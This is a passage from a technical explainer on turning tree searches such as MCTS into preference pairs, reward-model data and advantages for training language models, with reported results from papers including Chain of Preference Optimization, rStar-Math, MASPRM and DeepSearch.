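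Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?*, ran far more trials per problem. They kept only pairs whose values differed by more than 0.7 and had a separate fine-tuned model check the answer after every rollout. They used the pairs to train reward models, which can be reused on many later problems.

### When to spend the budget elsewhere

The 13,512 tokens used for one tree in the example would be enough to generate four plain samples on each of 11 prompts. At a success rate of one half, these samples would give about ten pairs, each on a different question, compared with an average of 2.4 pairs from the tree. Models trained on tree pairs usually score only zero to two points higher, so sampling more prompts is probably a better use of the tokens when suitable prompts are plentiful, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

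More samples per prompt help only up to a point, which was about 32 samples in Kim and colleagues' experiments. A developer can find this point without generating new answers for each sample size by using a technique from *Sample More, Reflect Less*. The developer generates one pool of answers per question, then repeatedly draws smaller sets from it to see how the results would change with fewer samples.

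Search is easier to justify when prompts are scarce or the policy rarely solves them, but the saving depends on how many tokens it takes to recognise progress. Suppose a 256-token answer needs a good first half and a good second half, and the policy produces each with a probability of 0.1. Plain sampling needs 100 answers on average, or 25,600 tokens. With a perfect scorer to identify a good first half, the search would need about ten attempts at each half, or 2,560 tokens. If the search instead tests each first half with ten rollouts, it misses 35 percent of the good ones and needs about 22,000 tokens, only slightly fewer than plain sampling.

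## How does this relate to search by reasoning models while they answer?

The word "search" is often used for three activities that work differently. A developer can run a search once to make training data, or run one every time the model answers a question. Reasoning models also do something that resembles search within a single long answer, when they try an approach, check it and go back.

| | Search program at answer time | One long chain of reasoning | Search for training data |
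|---|---|---|---|
| What decides where to branch | A program outside the model | The model, as it writes | A program outside the model |
| What happens to a failed attempt | The program leaves that branch | It stays in the text, and the model continues from there | It can become the rejected half of a pair |
| Effect on the weights | None | None, though earlier training taught the behaviour | Training on the data changes them |
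| Cost of each later answer | Many times that of a plain answer | That of a long answer | That of a plain answer |

### Search programs that steer the model

In Tree of Thoughts (2023), the model proposes and scores several next steps, and a program keeps the most promising ones. RAP (2023) uses MCTS instead, and the model predicts both the situation each step would lead to and the step's reward. In some later methods, each node is a complete answer and each branch is a rewrite of it.

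*When LLM Meets Tree Search* reports typical gains of 10 to 40 percent for MCTS methods over plain decoding in mathematics and code, but usually marginal gains for open-ended text. The survey advises against tree search when questions are easy or when checking the steps would use up most of the compute. In these cases, re-ranking a few complete answers or taking a majority vote is often better.

### Training a model to skip the search

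Search at answer time and search for training data both rely on the model finding better answers with search than without it. Training on the search results is meant to teach the model to give those better answers directly. The improved model can then guide a stronger search, as in AlphaZero.

Paul Christiano described this loop in general terms in a 2017 post, "AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification". In the amplification step, a program calls a weak policy many times to reach a better decision than the policy would make in one call. The policy then learns to predict that decision directly, a step now usually called distillation. Christiano presented AlphaGo Zero as an example, with MCTS as the amplifier, and hoped a similar scheme could help align more general systems.

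Fine-tuning on the best path from a search is the simplest form of distillation. Preference pairs add information about the rejected steps.

### Chain of Preference Optimization

*Chain of Preference Optimization* is the clearest test of this trade because it compares the trained model with the search that produced its data. The search is a Tree of Thoughts, which explores level by level and has no visit counts or rollouts. It works as follows:

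1. The policy writes ten candidates for the next step.
2. The policy judges whether each candidate is "likely" or "impossible" to help answer the question, which gives it 10 points or 1. The program repeats this and averages the scores.
3. The program keeps the five best candidates and extends them, until the search reaches a final answer.
4. Every step on a selected path becomes a chosen step, and its siblings outside the selected paths become rejected steps.

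The method never uses an answer key. A step's label depends on whether it lies on a selected path, so a step that scores 23 can be preferred to a sibling that scores 32. About 200 questions gave about 6,500 pairs, or about 33 per question.

The researchers trained three models with DPO on these pairs and tested them on seven datasets covering question answering, fact checking and arithmetic. They also fine-tuned each model on the selected paths alone. Times are average seconds per question on one A100 processor.

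| Model | Search: accuracy | Search: seconds | Fine-tuned on paths: accuracy | Trained on pairs: accuracy | Trained on pairs: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 39.1 | 1,749 | 38.3 | 40.9 | 38 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 45.8 | 2,187 | 43.1 | 45.2 | 56 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8 | 4,229 | 45.8 | 49.1 | 48 |

Training on pairs raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 points over the original models answering without search. The trained models were about as accurate as the search and 57.5 times faster on average. Two of the three were more accurate than the search they had learned from, which is possible because training averages out some of the noise in the search's estimates.

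For LLaMA2-7B, searching 200 training questions at 1,749 seconds (about 29 minutes) each would take about 97 hours. Each later answer takes about 1,711 seconds less than running the search, so the time saved would match the initial search time after roughly 204 answers, not counting the training itself. A more efficient search implementation would reduce the saving per answer.

The researchers used at most 300 test questions per dataset, and they chose these kinds of tasks because Tree of Thoughts had already improved results on them. The results therefore show that training can capture a gain from search when there is one, but they don't show how often search helps.

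Further experiments with LLaMA2-7B used Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each require combining several facts:

- **Rejected steps.** It made little difference whether the rejected steps were the lowest-scoring siblings, all lower-scoring siblings or all siblings off the path.
- **Amount of data.** Training on pairs from fewer than 80 questions made the model worse than no training. Accuracy passed the original model's at 120 questions and then levelled off.
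- **Whole paths.** Pairing complete paths instead of single steps lowered accuracy by 4.6 percent in relative terms, to below that of fine-tuning on the selected paths. The shared opening made up 28 percent of the text on average.

After two rounds of the procedure, search no longer improved the model's accuracy on Bamboogle. Without search, accuracy rose from 29.6 to 32.0 percent after one round and 33.6 after two. With search, it went from 33.6 to 34.4 and back to 33.6. A third round lowered accuracy without search to 31.2. The researchers suspect that training made the model's outputs less varied, which left the search fewer alternatives to choose from. Bamboogle has 125 questions, so the rise from 29.6 to 33.6 percent amounts to five more correct answers, and the pattern is suggestive at best.

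### More training or more samples?

Xie and colleagues compared their MCTS training with self-consistency, a simpler method that uses compute at answer time. They sampled many answers from the model without MCTS training and took the most common one. The MCTS-trained model gave a single answer, choosing the most probable token at each step.

| Test | Self-consistency | Training with MCTS pairs |
|---|---|---|
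| SciQ | levels off at about 84 | 88.6 |
| MATH | above 35 and still rising | about 32.2 |

The science questions in SciQ were not used in training, so the gain there reflects more than practice on the same questions. Training also achieved a better best result than sampling on ARC-C, but sampling did better on MATH. Xie and colleagues attribute the MATH result to earlier fine-tuning on similar problems, which they say had already taught the model most of what it could learn from this kind of training.

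Poor labels may also have contributed, because the model's unreliable self-evaluation on MATH helped guide the search. Majority voting works whenever the right answer is the most common one, even if the model can't judge its individual steps reliably.

The two methods also use compute at different times. Training takes the same amount of compute however many questions users ask later, while drawing 64 samples per question takes 64 times as much compute as drawing one, every time a user asks a question. A developer can also combine the two methods by sampling several answers from the trained model.

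### Search inside one long answer

Reasoning models can explore alternatives without any search program. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train a base model that had learned only to predict text. The rewards depended only on the final answer's correctness and format. During training, the model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME 2024. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, often after writing "wait".

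When a reasoning model backtracks within a single chain, it can't delete text, so the failed attempt stays in the context. The model can learn from the failure, but the text also takes up space and may mislead later steps. When a tree search program abandons a branch, it returns to an earlier prefix, and the next attempt starts without any trace of the failure.

The DeepSeek researchers argue that independent samples can't replace reasoning in one chain. On AIME 2024, a majority vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 percent with a single answer. But the two models differ in their training and knowledge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that reasoning.

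Models that reason in long chains of thought could still benefit from an outside search. DeepSeek-R1 produced at least one correct answer in 64 attempts on 90.0 percent of the problems, and majority voting raised its accuracy from 79.8 to 86.7 percent. The researchers suggest that MCTS could complement long reasoning in the same way.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on MCTS

DeepSeek tried MCTS while developing R1 and dropped it. The aim was to make the model benefit more from extra compute at answer time, and the attempt followed AlphaGo and AlphaZero:

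1. A prompt asked the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, so that a program could branch between them.
2. MCTS looked for answers to a collection of training questions, guided by a value model that the researchers had trained beforehand.
3. The researchers trained both the policy and the value model on the questions and the answers found.
4. They repeated the process with the improved models.

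DeepSeek gives two main reasons why Monte Carlo tree search failed to scale. One is the number of possible continuations. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are ten billion possible two-token sequences. DeepSeek therefore limited how far the search could expand each node, but found that this could trap the model in a local optimum, a solution that is better than its close alternatives but not the best available.

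Suppose a search is limited to four sampled candidates at a node, and each sample has a 5 percent chance of being the step that leads to the right answer. The search will miss that step with a probability of 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent. When it does, more trials through the same four candidates can't find it.

The other reason is the value model. It guides every step of the search, so its errors affect everything the search produces, and DeepSeek found it inherently difficult to train one that could judge small steps in text. AlphaGo relied on a value model that improved along with the policy, which DeepSeek couldn't reproduce. The paper concludes that MCTS can improve answers when paired with a pre-trained value model, but that repeated self-improvement through search remains a significant challenge.

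DeepSeek trained on the answers that the search found and does not describe training on comparisons between branches, so this is not a negative result for sibling preference pairs. A sibling pair only requires correctly ranking two steps that follow the same prefix, which is easier than estimating the value of any prefix. Rollouts can also provide that ranking without a value model, though they take a lot of compute. But the limit on candidates affects preference pairs too, because a step that never enters the tree can't become a chosen step.

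The account also gives no scores, model sizes or search budgets for the attempt, so readers can't tell how close it came to working. The researchers say the failure does not mean such methods can't produce good reasoning models, and *rStar-Math*, by Guan and colleagues, made a similar loop work in mathematics. The account does show that a leading developer with a strong base model got better results from reinforcement learning on final answers.

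### Teaching a model to write out its search

A third option is to turn the search into text and train the model to write the whole process, including the mistakes. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this for Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. With four numbers, there are 24 choices for the first operation (6 pairs × 4 operators), 12 for the second and 4 for the third, or 1,152 sequences in all.

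Twelve simple search programs produced 500,000 searches, recorded as text that included each state, each return to an earlier state and each check against the target. Only 57 percent of the searches found a solution. One model with 250 million parameters was trained on these records, and another on the shortest correct solution to each of the same 500,000 problems.

The model trained on the searches solved 51.27 percent of new problems, against 25.73 percent for the model trained only on correct solutions, even though its data contained 215,000 fewer solutions. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the search-trained models solved 36 percent of the problems that the search programs had failed on.

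DPO trains the model to avoid failed branches, whereas Stream of Search trains it to write a failed step and then recover from it. DPO suits a model that should answer briefly, and Stream of Search suits one that can explore at length before answering.

The main obstacle is the length of the searches. Gandhi and colleagues report that a search with five input numbers can take 60,000 tokens, while their model could read only 4,096. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) explains that Stream of Search therefore used shorter searches guided by rules of thumb, which solved fewer problems.

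Countdown has simple rules and exact states, so it was unclear at first whether the approach would carry over to ordinary reasoning. In January 2025, *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* still called it an open question in public research whether language models could carry out complex search strategies in their own text.

Six months later, *ASTRO* (Kim, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to mathematics with MCTS. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct proposed eight candidates at each expansion, and the search ran 16 rollouts from each candidate over 32 iterations. That allows up to 4,096 rollouts per problem, far more than in most of the preference-data searches described above.

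A program then turned each tree into a single path. The path follows a branch to a wrong answer, returns to the last step it shares with a correct branch, and continues to the right answer. A rewriting step turned the path into ordinary prose with phrases of doubt and reconsideration. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on about 36,000 of these solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. The starting scores below are derived from the reported gains.

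| Stage | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.8 | 37.5 | 10.0 |
| After training on search traces | 69.6 | 55.0 | 13.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 81.8 | 64.4 | 30.0 |

Reinforcement learning produced most of the gain on MATH-500 and AIME, so the table alone doesn't show that the traces mattered. Better evidence comes from a control model that trained on the same problems without search traces and did worse both after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. This suggests that training on MCTS traces can give a model behaviors that help in later training, even if no search program runs when it answers.

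Backtracking in text isn't always the best use of tokens. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) compared it with parallel attempts on Countdown and Sudoku, and found that the better method depended on the task, model size and training. Models trained on detailed search records could become too wordy, or stick to the search strategy in the records when a better one existed. Reinforcement learning helped the backtracking models discover more efficient strategies.

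Reinforcement learning does not necessarily teach a model to search further ahead. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on chess. Before each move, the models wrote out a tree of possible continuations, one line of play after another. In the two runs examined in detail, reinforcement learning led the models to consider more alternatives and better moves, but the trees hardly became deeper. The models still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves. These two models had only 20 and 50 million parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

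Some methods combine a search program with a model that can backtrack. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) trains a model to learn when and where to backtrack. A search algorithm then uses this ability at answer time, without a separate reward model.

### Learning the search policy itself

Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models as Implicit Tree Search*, use preference optimization to train a second model that stands in for MCTS. They start from a 2020 result by Jean-Bastien Grill and colleagues. As a search like AlphaZero's runs more trials, the share of visits it gives each step approaches

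$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\lambda\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\alpha(s) - Q(s,a)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the policy's probability for step $a$ after prefix $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the step's Q value. The weight $\lambda$ keeps the result close to the policy and shrinks as the number of trials grows. The number $\alpha(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the policy gives two steps a probability of 0.5 each, and their Q values are 0.6 and 0.2. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the formula gives them probabilities of 0.81 and 0.19. With $\lambda = 0.05$, which corresponds to a longer search, it gives them 0.94 and 0.06.

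Ordinary MCTS approximates these probabilities by counting visits. The second model learns to produce them directly. Solving the formula for the Q value shows how preference pairs can train it:

$$Q(s,a) = \alpha(s) - \lambda\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi^*(a \mid s)}$$

The term $\alpha(s)$ is hard to compute but depends only on the prefix, so it cancels when one sibling's Q value is subtracted from the other's. The term $Z(x)$ cancels in DPO for the same reason. In the example with $\lambda = 0.2$, the two ratios are 0.62 and 2.62. Multiplying their difference of 2 by 0.2 gives 0.4, the gap between the Q values. The two models' probabilities therefore replace a separate value model.

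Chen, Lai and colleagues tested the method against MCTS with a learned value function. They used LLaMA2-7B for the first two tests and Qwen1.5-32B for MATH. In Game24, the model must write an arithmetic expression that makes 24 from four numbers.

| Method | GSM8K | Game24 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decoding | 41.4 | 12.7 | 36.1 |
| MCTS | 51.9 | 63.3 | 36.0 |
| Implicit tree search | 53.2 | 67.6 | 39.8 |

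The method still searches at answer time. On GSM8K it used 561 tokens per question, the same as MCTS and almost six times as many as plain decoding. Sampling whole answers and re-ranking them with a reward model scored 52.3 with 500 tokens, so the method's advantage over re-ranking is small there. The method also keeps a second language model in memory. On MATH, replacing that model with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lowered the score from 39.8 to 37.9.

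The policy in this method also went through five rounds of preference training. Chen, Lai and colleagues don't report how well the trained policy does on these tests with plain decoding, so some of the improvement may come from the policy itself giving better answers rather than from better search.

### What is public about the leading models

DeepSeek-R1 is the best documented of the well-known reasoning models. Its published recipe combines reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on selected samples and contains no tree search. The developers of the leading closed models have published far less. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it credited large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought and did not say whether tree search played any part. In July 2025, Google described the Deep Think mode of its Gemini models as exploring several solutions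 in parallel and combining them. That is answer-time search in a broad sense, but it doesn't require a tree, visit counts or Q values.

There seems to be no public information on whether the leading models of 2026 use explicit tree search, either at answer time or to make training data. We can't tell from their behaviour either. A model that writes "wait" and changes its approach may have learned this from reinforcement learning alone, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did, or from search trees rewritten as text, as in *ASTRO*. During a long delay before an answer, a model could be generating one long chain of reasoning, many parallel chains or a tree.

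Published research gives little reason to assume that tree search is standard. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (August 2026) lists many active lines of work but names compute and unreliable rewards as the two main bottlenecks. It also notes that tree search is hard to run in parallel, which slows the repeated rounds of search and training needed to build the results into a model.

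## Are preference pairs the best use of a search tree?

Besides preference pairs, a finished search tree can supply good answers to imitate, scores for training a reward model, or rewards for reinforcement learning. A small example shows how these uses differ. The policy proposes two possible opening steps for a problem, A and B, and two possible next steps after each. The search then runs ten rollouts from each of the four resulting prefixes.

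| Step | Comes after | Correct rollouts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the problem | 14 of 20 | 0.7 |
| B | the problem | 8 of 20 | 0.4 |
| A1 | A | 9 of 10 | 0.9 |
| A2 | A | 5 of 10 | 0.5 |
| B1 | B | 5 of 10 | 0.5 |
| B2 | B | 3 of 10 | 0.3 |

| Use of the tree | What the training data contains | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the best path | A correct answer through A and A1 | Every other branch |
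| Preference pairs | A over B, A1 over A2, B1 over B2 | The size of the gaps: 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 |
| Reward model trained on Q values | All six success rates | None of the scores, but the policy itself doesn't change |
| Reinforcement learning | How far each step is above or below average | Few of the scores, but the data soon go out of date |

### Imitating the best path

Fine-tuning on the best path raises the probability of every token in it, including the opening it shares with sibling answers, so it can make a rare but good opening more common. A preference pair whose answers branch after that opening can't do this directly, because the shared opening cancels out of the DPO loss. But fine-tuning gives the model no information about the alternatives, because the training text would be the same whether A2 had succeeded in eight of its ten rollouts or in none.

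Training on preference pairs usually gives some improvement over only fine-tuning on paths from the same trees. In *Chain of Preference Optimization*, models trained on pairs scored 2.1 to 3.3 points higher than models fine-tuned on the selected paths. In *FastMCTS*, adding DPO after fine-tuning raised scores on the English tests by about one point. Several other recipes also fine-tune the policy to write good answers first, then train it on pairs to teach it which alternatives to avoid.

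### The process preference model in rStar-Math

In *rStar-Math*, Guan and colleagues call the reward model that they trained on preference pairs a process preference model. It reads a prefix and a candidate step and returns a score. Its loss is the Bradley–Terry formula that also underlies DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(f(s,a_w) - f(s,a_l)\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the model's score, $s$ is the shared prefix, $a_w$ is a step with a high Q value and $a_l$ is a step with a low one. The pair changes only the scores of this model, which is separate from the policy and then guides the policy's search. DPO would instead use the pair to change the policy's own probabilities.

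The obvious alternative to preference pairs is to train the reward model to predict each Q value. *rStar Paper Explained*, a blog post about the method by gyanendradas, explains that precise Q values are hard to obtain for every step and that errors in them make the reward model worse, whereas a ranking needs only the right order. With eight rollouts, the measured success rate of a step with a true rate of 0.8 is typically off by 0.14, but the search will still rank that step above one with a true rate of 0.2 about 99 percent of the time.

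Li and Li also prefer ranking, but their reason is that classifying each step separately ignores how the steps of a solution relate to one another.

Guan and colleagues report that the finished system raised the MATH score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 58.8 to 90.0 percent and that of the smaller Phi3-mini from 41.4 to 86.4 percent. OpenAI's o1-preview, then a leading reasoning model, scored 85.5 percent. On AIME, the system solved an average of 8 of 15 problems. The system got its scores by searching at answer time, guided by the process preference model. They reflect a better policy, a better scorer and more computation per answer, so they don't show how much the preference pairs contributed.

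### Pairs against Q values on the same trees

*MASPRM* compares the two kinds of training more directly. It trains a scorer for teams of language models in which each member writes one message, and each message is a step in the tree. On arithmetic problems, for example, a reader restates the question, a planner proposes a method, a solver carries it out and a verifier checks the result.

To select pairs, a program goes through the nodes as follows:

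1. Remove candidate messages that duplicate another after normalization.
2. Rank the rest by Q value.
3. Take up to four from the top and up to four from the bottom, with no overlap.
4. Pair the top messages with the bottom ones, ignoring ties, and keep at most eight pairs per tree.

In practice, the search gave each node at most three children, so the groups of four were never full and a node could produce at most two pairs.

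The researchers trained one version of the scorer on these pairs and another on the Q values from the same searches. They also trained an outcome model only on whether finished answers were correct. Each scorer guided a search of ten trials by a team of 1.5-billion-parameter models. MMLU tests general knowledge, and LogiQA tests logical reasoning about short passages.

| Scorer size | Training data | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | LogiQA |
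|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Outcomes | 66.8 | 45.3 | 66.2 | 40.2 |
| 1.5 billion | Q values | 65.5 | 44.1 | 67.6 | 41.9 |
| 1.5 billion | Pairs | 69.8 | 47.3 | 68.8 | 42.2 |
| 7 billion | Outcomes | 68.4 | 46.2 | 67.1 | 41.4 |
| 7 billion | Q values | 73.3 | 50.6 | 74.9 | 44.4 |
| 7 billion | Pairs | 82.9 | 51.8 | 75.2 | 45.5 |

Scorers trained on pairs beat those trained on Q values in all eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 9.6 points and 2.7 on average. The smallest leads mean little, since repeated runs of the pair-trained scorer differed by about 0.5 to 1 point. The pairs came from the best and worst siblings in the trees, while the Q values came from complete paths, so the choice of examples may explain some of the lead.

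The scorer is also fast. On GSM8K, it took 0.16 seconds to score a message, while a team member took about 19 seconds to write one.

### How can less information make a better scorer?

Converting Q values into preference pairs discards information, so it is surprising that training on pairs ever works better. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyses when this can happen and cites rStar-Math's own ablation, in which training on pairs gave higher accuracy than regression on Q values.

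Their analysis splits the reward for a step into two parts:

$$r(x,a) = q(x,a) + b(x)$$

Here $x$ is the context (the problem and the prefix) and $a$ is the step. The first term depends on the step, while $b(x)$ is the same for all siblings. In mathematics, $b(x)$ could be the problem's difficulty. Suppose two siblings have success rates of 0.9 and 0.7 in an easy problem, and two others have 0.3 and 0.1 in a hard one. A model trained on raw values has to learn how difficult each problem is, and errors in estimating difficulty can distort its scores for the steps. Subtracting one sibling's value from the other removes the difficulty and leaves 0.2 in both problems.

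The subtraction can also remove useful evidence. Suppose the policy nearly always uses algebra in some problems and a diagram in others. Siblings rarely differ in this choice, so comparing them reveals little about it, but comparing success rates across problems might reveal more. Lee and colleagues prove error bounds for linear scoring models, and these bounds favour neither method in every case. In their simulations, raw values worked better when they contained no shared disturbance and informative siblings were rare, while differences worked better as the disturbance grew.

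In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues trained simple scorers to pick the best of 1,000 stored answers to a prompt, using scores from three reward models. Learning from differences was clearly better once each training prompt had at least 64 scored answers. With 512 answers, it reduced the gap to the best stored answer by 10 to 24 percent. A node in a search tree usually has far fewer than 64 children. Their method also learned the size of each difference, which a preference pair discards.

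They tested tree data directly on problems from AMC12 and AIME, two American mathematics competitions. The Q values came from a search after eight rollouts. They left a 7-billion-parameter coding model unchanged and trained a small scoring layer on top of it, using either Q values or pairs made from them. Each scorer then guided a short search on 100 test problems:

| Scoring layer | Q values | Pairs |
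|---|---|---|
| Linear | 15% | 16% |
| One hidden layer | 10% | 13% |

The differences are one problem and three problems, from a single search run per scorer. They are too small to favour either method.

Pairs also don't directly compare steps that follow different prefixes, such as A2 and B1 in the example tree. This hurt the search in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* when the value model was trained only on comparisons, but it doesn't always hurt. With the larger pair-trained scorer in *MASPRM*, the search scored 77.5 on GSM8K when it kept three partial solutions and 73.4 when it kept one.

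### What do these reward models respond to?

A reward model trained on tree pairs learns whatever distinguishes the chosen steps from the rejected ones, which may not be the quality of the reasoning. Ma and colleagues tested this with trees in which each step had a thought, which described in words what to do next, and a calculation that carried it out. They trained four kinds of reward model, each of which could read different parts of the text. Each model then guided Llama-3-8B-Instruct by picking the best of five candidates at every step.

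They repeated the experiment with two base models for the reward model, DeepSeekMath-7B and Qwen2-7B:

| What the reward model could read | DeepSeekMath, GSM8K | DeepSeekMath, MATH | Qwen2, GSM8K | Qwen2, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 78.5 | 31.2 | 78.5 | 31.2 |
| All thoughts and calculations | 86.2 | 38.6 | 82.9 | 35.6 |
| All calculations, no thoughts | 85.8 | 39.6 | 83.8 | 35.1 |
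| The newest calculation only | 82.1 | 37.5 | 81.7 | 33.1 |
| Earlier text and the next thought, without its calculation | 79.4 | 31.0 | 81.7 | 31.4 |

Removing the thoughts made no significant difference in any of the four comparisons. Reading only the newest calculation gave roughly half to three quarters of the improvement from reading all of them. The rest required earlier calculations, so the reward models also learned something about whether a step follows from what came before.

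The reward models that had to judge a step from its plan, before the calculation, mostly failed. Ma and colleagues conclude that language models have difficulty assessing logic expressed in words. The labels may also have contributed, because the search scored each step after the calculation, while these reward models were given only the plan. If two sibling steps had nearly the same plan and one contained an arithmetic slip, the plans would not show which step the search had scored higher.

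The reward models also tended to score shorter solutions higher, although the search did not explicitly favour them. Ma and colleagues suggest this may be because the search did not concentrate enough on its best branches. Longer solutions also give the policy more chances to make a mistake, which would lower the success rates of the steps that lead to them.

### From sibling comparisons to advantages

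Reinforcement learning can use the tree's scores without a separate reward model. It works with the advantage of each step, which follows from the Q values:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s), \qquad V(s) = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\,Q(s,b)$$

$V(s)$ is the average result from prefix $s$, and $\pi(b \mid s)$ is the policy's probability for step $b$. The probabilities add up to one, so substituting the second formula into the first gives

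$$A(s,a) = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\,\bigl[Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)\bigr]$$

The advantage of a step is therefore its average lead over all the steps available at the node, weighted by how likely the policy is to take them. If the siblings in the example tree are equally likely, the advantages are half the gaps between them:

| Step | Q value | Value of the prefix before it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.55 | +0.15 |
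| B | 0.4 | 0.55 | −0.15 |
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| A2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| B1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| B2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

A2 and B1 have the same success rate, but their advantages have opposite signs because A2 made a good position worse and B1 made a poor one better. Training on advantages raises the probability of steps with positive advantages and lowers that of steps with negative ones, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Plain DPO initially gives all three pairs equal weight. The two methods differ most on near-ties, such as siblings with Q values of 0.51 and 0.49, whose advantages are only 0.01 and −0.01.

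Most of the tree methods below build on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which normally uses no tree. *CATPO* (2026) describes GRPO as follows. The policy writes a group of complete answers, a program scores them, and training normalizes the scores within the group, usually by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including those in the good opening lines of a failed solution.

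Applying the same normalization to siblings can again discard the size of the gap between their values. With two siblings, the standard deviation is half that gap, so the normalized advantages are always 1 and −1 and contain the same information as a preference pair.

### Tree methods in reinforcement learning

*TreeRPO* (2025) replaces GRPO's separate answers with a tree in which every node has the same number of continuations. It estimates each step's expected reward from the branches below it. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the MATH training problems with each method. After 360 training steps, the TreeRPO model outscored the GRPO model on all four mathematics benchmarks, by 2.4 points (OlympiadBench) to 3.5 points (MinervaMath). The TreeRPO model's answers were also 18.1 percent shorter on average.

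Those results don't show how much compute each method used. A tree that branches four ways at each of three levels requires generating 84 segments of text, while eight separate answers of three segments each require 24.

*TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) saves tokens by branching where the policy is most uncertain instead of at random. It samples each tree from the current policy and uses the tree to reward intermediate steps, without a separately trained reward model. For the same number of generated tokens, this search was more efficient than random branching. The trained models did better in mathematics and code than models trained with independent samples. TreePO, another method from 2025, aims mainly to reduce the computation needed for sampling. TreePO varies where branches diverge and reuses stored computations for shared prefixes, according to *Multi-Branch Policy Optimization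 for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) runs MCTS inside the training loop. The starting point was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that was improving very little after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The baselines continued that training with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. Scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Further training | Extra steps | GPU hours | Average score |
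|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 61.70 |
| DAPO | 325 | 326 | 61.78 |
| DAPO with a penalty for drift | 785 | 789 | 62.08 |
| DAPO with a penalty for drift | 1,875 | 1,883 | 62.02 |
| DeepSearch | 50 | 330 | 62.95 |

Tree search beat the baseline by 1.2 points with almost the same number of GPU hours, and beat the longest baseline by 0.9 points with less than a fifth of the GPU hours. This is a better test than most because it includes the compute used for search, but the gain is small and was measured on only one model, which had nearly stopped improving.

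Search was too slow to use on every problem. In a test on 1,200 very hard problems, each tree took 18 minutes on average. Wu and colleagues therefore searched only problems that the model rarely solved, typically those it had failed in all four trial attempts. They stored any correct solutions the search found so that later rounds could train on them without searching again.

Their scores differ from the plain success rates in the example tree because each result adds to the scores of the steps that led to it, with a larger share going to later steps. In a ten-step answer, the third step gets 0.3 of the final reward and the eighth gets 0.8. To get the advantage, they subtract the average final reward of the whole tree instead of the value of the prefix. In the example, that would mean subtracting 0.55 from every success rate, giving B1 an advantage of −0.05 and B2 an advantage of −0.25. Training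 would push both down, but B1 would still gain on B2 because it is pushed down less.

These details made a large difference. The first version of the method scored 60.27, lower than the model it started from:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 61.70 |
| First version | 60.27 |
| New update rule, same final reward for every step | 61.38 |
| Separate score for each step | 61.85 |
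| Scores normalized by mean and standard deviation | 62.27 |
| Scores normalized by mean only | 62.32 |
| New rule for choosing which node to expand | 62.95 |

Giving each step its own score added about half a point over giving all steps the final reward. The node-selection rule added slightly more. It compares unexpanded nodes across the whole tree, whereas ordinary MCTS restarts from the root each time. The table uses the same benchmarks as the final comparison, so some of the finished version's lead may come from choices that happened to suit those benchmarks.

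The method also learns from searches that find no correct answer, by using the wrong answer the model was most confident in. Choosing a random wrong answer instead lowered the average score from 62.95 to 62.09. Preference-pair recipes that accept chosen steps only from correct paths would discard these search trees.

The 2026 methods are designed to get more useful comparisons from each tree. If all siblings have the same score, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them. *CATPO* measures how informative each tree is, uses written critiques to repair uninformative ones, and gives informative trees more weight in training. *Multi-Branch Policy Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* extends the approach to questions about images. It uses the image and the text to decide where to branch, then calculates advantages among siblings that share a prefix.

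Running time remains a problem. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* found that trees can take longer to generate than separate answers, even at similar token counts.

### Has reinforcement learning displaced pairs?

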